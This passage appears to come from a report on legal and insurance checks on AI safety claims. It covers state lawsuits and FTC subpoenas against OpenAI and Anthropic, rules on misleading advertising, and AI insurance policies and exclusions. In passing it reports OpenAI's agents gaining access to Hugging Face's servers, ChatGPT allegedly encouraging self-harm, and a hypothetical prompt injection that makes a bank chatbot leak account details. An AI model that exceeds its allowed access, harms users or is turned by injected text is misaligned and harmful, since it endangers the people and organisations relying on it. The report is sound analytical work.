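On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and given bad medical advice, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

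According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. These cases will be harder to decide than Workado's because safety has no agreed numerical measure, so the states' claim that OpenAI knew about the dangers may matter more than any test. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

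Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The complaint cites an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The request to stop testing is an unusual attempt to use consumer law against severe risks, and a court could accept the claims about ChatGPT but still refuse to restrict research on other models.

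State lawsuits can involve far more money than the FTC's AI cases have. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety.

### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day as the eight lawsuits. It confirmed only that it was seeking information about possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

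*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An investigator comparing the companies' claims about safeguards with their practice would request these documents, but they could also support a privacy case. The FTC has not publicly identified any statement that it considers misleading.

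Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is used to gather evidence, so the FTC has not yet accused either company of wrongdoing. Under its 1984 policy, the agency expected to keep most investigations of the evidence for advertising claims private until they ended, so outsiders may learn little more before it files a complaint or drops the matter.

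### Claims to investors

*AI washing* means exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much AI it uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act when companies do this to investors. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, whose voice system takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto had told investors that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, when in fact people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and financial condition.

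Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a restaurant that had bought Presto's system would get nothing from the SEC's case. But customers can still use the disclosures the law requires. A company that plans to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business. A bank choosing between guardrails could read the risk section of a listed seller's filings and ask the seller about anything missing from its brochure.

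### British and European rules

The UK and the EU also forbid misleading commercial claims. A 2024 act lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Separate regulations cover advertising that misleads businesses, and these would apply to a guardrail maker's claims to a bank. The UK's advertising code, like the FTC's rule, requires advertisers to hold evidence for an objective claim before they publish it.

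The EU has one directive on misleading consumers and another on misleading business customers. Both allow courts or regulators to make a company produce evidence for its factual claims.

There is no prominent British or EU case of an authority using these rules against the seller of an AI safety product. Perhaps the closest is an investigation that Italy's competition authority opened in June 2025 into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce made-up information. Unlike Workado's case, which was about a false number, this one is about a missing warning.

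### What the cases leave out

Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, accessiBe and Pieces all made checkable claims, such as a number or the word "zero". None of the five sells guardrails, audits or tests of advanced models, so the cases provide little evidence about how common false claims are in that part of the market. Because there are so few cases, a seller's clean record is also not evidence of honesty.

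All five companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the allegations were true or how much testing a 98 per cent claim needs. Other sellers can read the orders for guidance, but the orders bind only the companies that agreed to them.

Enforcement also comes late. More than two years passed between the stabbing and the order against Evolv. Ferguson has defended waiting, telling Congress, "We see how things go and then we address problems as they arise," according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. Waiting can work for a detector that misjudges blog posts, because the errors are frequent and mostly reversible, but it would be a poor way to learn that a product for controlling highly capable AI does not work.

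Vague promises are harder, though not always impossible, to challenge in court. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes lawsuits by Utah, Texas and Arkansas against Snap, which had called its chatbot "safe and age-appropriate". The states alleged that the chatbot told users how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. Although the promise was vague, the alleged answers contradicted it under any reasonable definition of "safe".

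A seller that makes no promises faces even less legal risk. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, cites an earlier case in which the agency decided it could not treat pure silence about a danger as deception. The agency can sometimes treat such silence as an unfair practice, but it must then show that consumers suffered harm.

The FTC may soon interpret companies' general promises more broadly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft policy on companies that alter their AI systems' answers. The draft mainly addresses hidden political bias. According to Moriarty, the draft treats companies' general descriptions of their AI as an implied promise of unbiased answers, and the same reasoning could cover an implied promise to keep users' data secure. A guardrail maker that advertised only "complete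 peace of mind" might then need evidence for what customers reasonably took that to mean.

### Could the rule discourage honest sellers?

Critics worry that strict rules on advertising also suppress useful information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of breakfast cereals. Advertisements about some cereals' health benefits led competitors to make similar claims, and the public learned more about nutrition. A false claim would have done little harm and a correct one had a large benefit, so demanding near-certain proof would have been a mistake.

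Legal cases over safety claims could also discourage makers of AI safety products from publishing test results. Suppose one guardrail maker publishes a test in which its product caught 85 per cent of attacks, and another advertises only "enterprise-grade protection". If the first product later catches only 60 per cent of a customer's attacks, its maker may have to defend the published figure to a regulator, while the second maker has no figure to defend, even if its product is worse. Lawyers could reasonably advise both to publish no test results, and buyers would lose the comparison they most need.

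But the FTC's rule is milder than strict liability, under which a seller would be at fault whenever its product fell short of the claim. The seller needs reasonable evidence when it makes the claim, and the agency considers the cost of getting that evidence. The first maker would have a good defence if it had described its test accurately, including the version, the attacks and the number of attempts. The rule penalises sellers who present such a result as a promise about every attack.

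Sellers that publish no test results are a harder problem, because the rule doesn't require them to test their products or publish the results. Regulators could make publishing safer by promising not to act against a seller that follows a standard test and reports all of its results. Large buyers can act sooner by refusing to consider a guardrail without such a report.

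## Insurance: what premiums and exclusions reveal about safety products

A regulator can punish a guardrail maker for a false claim but cannot make it find out how well its product works. An insurer that covers the guardrail's users has a financial reason to find out, because it pays when the guardrail fails. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that auditors have no comparable stake in the risks they assess, and expect insurers to hire good auditors and turn away careless customers.

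### What a premium could tell a buyer

Suppose the bank has a 5 per cent chance each year of an incident that would cost it £1 million. Its expected loss is £50,000 a year, and an insurer would charge that much as a premium, before adding its own costs and profit. A guardrail costs £20,000 a year. If it cuts the chance of an incident to 1 per cent, the premium falls to £10,000 and the bank is £20,000 a year better off after paying for the guardrail. If it cuts the chance only to 4 per cent, the premium falls by £10,000, half the cost of the guardrail. The guardrail saves the bank money only if it brings the chance below 3 per cent.

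Instead of judging a particular guardrail itself, the bank can ask for insurance quotes with and without it, provided the insurer can judge it. An insurer that cannot tell effective guardrails from useless ones must offer the same discount for both. If it thinks 30 per cent of them work, it will take £12,000 off the premium, which will not cover the price of even an excellent guardrail. A small discount can therefore mean either that the product is weak or that the insurer doesn't know whether it works. A large discount is better evidence that the product works, because an insurer that grants one by mistake loses money.

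Insurance also gives the bank less reason to be careful, a problem known as *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the usual remedies: insurers leave customers with part of each loss, monitor them, set conditions and refuse claims from those who break them. On Trout's account, insurance reduces harm only when these remedies outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

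### Policies on sale in late 2026

AIUC insures AI agents that have passed its AIUC-1 standard. Its policies pay up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures before the company got its policy. The simulations were modelled on real incidents, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*.

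Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered AI errors since 2018. Its aiSure policies pay when a model performs worse than expected in daily use. In Munich Re's example, a bank wants to use a model to value houses before granting mortgages, and Munich Re reviews the model before insuring it. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic, a Bermuda insurer, sells a version that pays when a model misses an accuracy target that the AI provider and its customer agreed on beforehand.

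Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells liability cover through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its policy covers claims over what an AI system said or did, including leaks that involved no break-in, and it also covers some regulatory investigations. Lloyd's says Armilla uses independent evaluations of models to decide what to cover.

| | What triggers payment | Maximum cover | Check before cover |
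|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses from a certified agent's actions | $50 million | Audit and simulated attacks |
| Munich Re with Mosaic | A model misses an agreed performance target | €15 million | Technical review of the model |
| Armilla | A legal claim or investigation over an AI system's output or actions | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | Evaluation of the model |

The event that triggers a payout determines which failures an insurer has reason to care about. Munich Re can compare a valuation with the price the house later sells for. It could similarly insure a guardrail's false-alarm rate, because blocked customers complain. The guardrail's detection rate would be much harder to insure, because nobody counts the attacks that get through unnoticed. Armilla pays only after a claim or an investigation, so a leak that no customer discovers doesn't cost it anything or affect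 its prices.

The firm that designs a policy may not be the one that pays claims. Armilla is a *managing general agent*, meaning it writes policies on behalf of insurers such as Chaucer, AXIS and Convex. AIUC's policies are also backed by outside insurers. Such agents usually earn commission on the policies they sell, so they have less to lose from a bad test than the insurers do. However, insurers can drop an agent whose customers make too many claims.

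A seller can also back its own product. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that monitors a company's AI agents, blocks bad actions and covers the remaining risk with its own money. This comes close to Spence's condition for a good signal, because a seller with a poor monitor would face more claims. But Harbor can only pay claims with the money it has, and it had just raised $10 million.

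### Insurers that exclude AI

Businesses commonly buy *general liability* insurance, which covers harms they cause to others, such as injury, property damage and defamation. These policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Trout and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still of this kind in March 2026.

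Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, introduced three optional exclusions. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the part of the cover that includes defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work. The forms define generative AI as any trained model that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a bank's chatbot falsely told a shop that a customer was a fraudster, a policy with CG 40 48 would probably not pay for the resulting lawsuit.

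W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions with American regulators. The regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies covering directors and professional mistakes, applies even when a customer fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. But filing a form only allows an insurer to use it. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

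These exclusions provide almost no evidence about safety products because they apply equally to a company with an excellent guardrail and a company with none. They do suggest that insurers priced their older policies without AI in mind and are not confident that they can correct those prices.

### Why cover is growing and shrinking at once

A general liability insurer may charge two similar banks the same premium even though one uses AI to draft letters and the other lets AI move money. If the insurer excludes AI risks, it can keep its price for everything else, and a specialist can ask about the AI system, test it and charge for it separately. Chaucer divides coverage this way, with break-ins and outages in its own cyber policy and AI errors in a separate policy from Armilla.

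Exclusions also create customers for the specialists. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost, and Armilla (2026) announced its $25 million limit with a headline about traditional insurers retreating. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse risky customers. Larger insurers are adding cover too. In *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, McGee (2026) reports that CFC followed Beazley in September by offering explicit AI cover within its intellectual property policy.

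Specialist insurers can offer cover that general insurers are afraid to sell because the specialists set low limits on payouts. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher, and that current policies are expensive and often narrow in scope.

Splitting cover between policies creates disputes over which one should pay. The insurer Chubb warns that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or breach of privacy. If a prompt injection makes the bank's chatbot leak account details, one insurer could call it a cyberattack and another an AI error. Chaucer and Armilla have rules for dividing such losses between their policies, but a bank that buys from two unconnected insurers may have to argue with both.

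### Can insurers tell which products work?

Insurers could find differences between AI developers if they looked. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several developers' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. An insurer that ran such a test could charge higher premiums to developers with weaker safeguards.

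Connecting a safeguard to actual losses is harder because the market for AI cover is new. An insurer with records from a thousand banks could soon tell a good guardrail from a useless one. But suppose an insurer covers only 50 similar banks, half with a guardrail that cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 1 per cent and half without one. In more than one year in five, none of the 50 would make a claim. By the time a pattern emerged, the banks would have changed their models and attackers would have changed their methods.

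Public records don't fill the gap. AIUC's index suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but Trout and colleagues admit that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions and that many cases end in private settlements.

They therefore propose using scores from technical tests in place of missing claims data. This is sensible, but it changes what a buyer can infer from a premium. If an insurer gives a discount because a product passed AIUC-1, the discount shows that the insurer trusts the test. It isn't separate evidence that the test works until the insurer has enough claims to check. Kvist's comparison with airbags overlooks this difference, since car insurers had accident records to consult.

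Shared technology makes AI risks more expensive to insure. Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models that companies build on, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing £1 million, it expects to pay £10 million a year. When the losses are independent, it will pay over £20 million less than once in 500 years. If one faulty model would cause all the losses together, the average is still £10 million a year, but once in a hundred years the insurer has to pay £1 billion. It therefore has to hold far more money in reserve and charge customers for doing so.

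If an insurer persuaded all its customers to buy the best guardrail, a single new attack that defeated that guardrail could lead to claims from all of them at once. The insurer might reasonably prefer them to use a mixture of products, including some that perform slightly worse in tests.

Insurers can exclude failures of the underlying model, and Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now. They warn that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from how the customer set it up. A bank that buys a policy with this exclusion should find out before an incident what records it would need to make a claim.

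### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record on rewarding good security is mixed. Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and softened the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. While insurers were competing hard for customers, any that required better security risked losing business to less demanding rivals.

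Insurers also had poor information. Many relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often filled in wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Insurers kept their claims data to themselves, and major ones did not form a partnership to pool it until 2021. Automated scans of customers' systems and data from cloud providers have since given them better information. Even so, insurance covers only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at an insured company, so the insurer's stake in preventing one is smaller than it appears.

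None of this shows whether the companies that got better terms later suffered fewer attacks. Insurers required a control because they believed it worked, but testing that belief would require comparing claims from similar companies with and without the control.

Sceptics point to cases, summarised in Trout (2025), in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. Hiding information is especially damaging in a market where buyers already hear little about failures.

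AI insurers may not be able to reuse cyber insurers' checklists. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells insurers evidence about AI risks, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally's business benefits from this figure, but it is consistent with many AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, which multi-factor authentication does not prevent.

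Insurers have had more success in other fields. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers worked with anaesthetists to pool confidential claims and work out what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths under anaesthetic fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and experts widely credit the project with a large part of this, though other medical improvements also helped. Conditions were much more favourable than they are for guardrails, because a death under anaesthetic is hard to overlook and patients do not try to get around the doctor's precautions.

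### Losses larger than any policy

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with its one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £100 billion of harm, holds a £50 million policy. The insurer's expected loss is only £50,000 a year, so it would not pay for a thorough audit of the developer, let alone for new research into controlling AI.

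Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion and virtually none above that. Governments would have to provide most of the cover for larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, though no institution can insure against human extinction.

Insurers can sometimes price rare disasters, however. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers, who had employed engineers and inspected the plants, were roughly right. AI insurers could also carry out inspections, but AI systems change every few months and fail in ways that nobody fully understands.

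Trout (2025) argues that insurance could be most useful for catastrophes of this kind, but only if governments require it. Trout proposes that a few leading developers buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to insist on inspections. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would then be judging its own safeguards.

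Most of the people arguing for AI insurance would gain if more of it were sold. Trout works for AIUC, which sells a standard, audits and insurance together, although AIUC did not fund the 2025 article. AIUC staff also led the 2026 report, with co-authors who work for the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. The report discloses the conflict of interest and cites a survey in which over 90 per cent of business leaders said they needed insurance for generative AI. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re tells AI companies that cover can win customers' trust and shorten sales. An AI company therefore has a good reason to buy a policy even if neither it nor the insurer knows whether its safeguards work.
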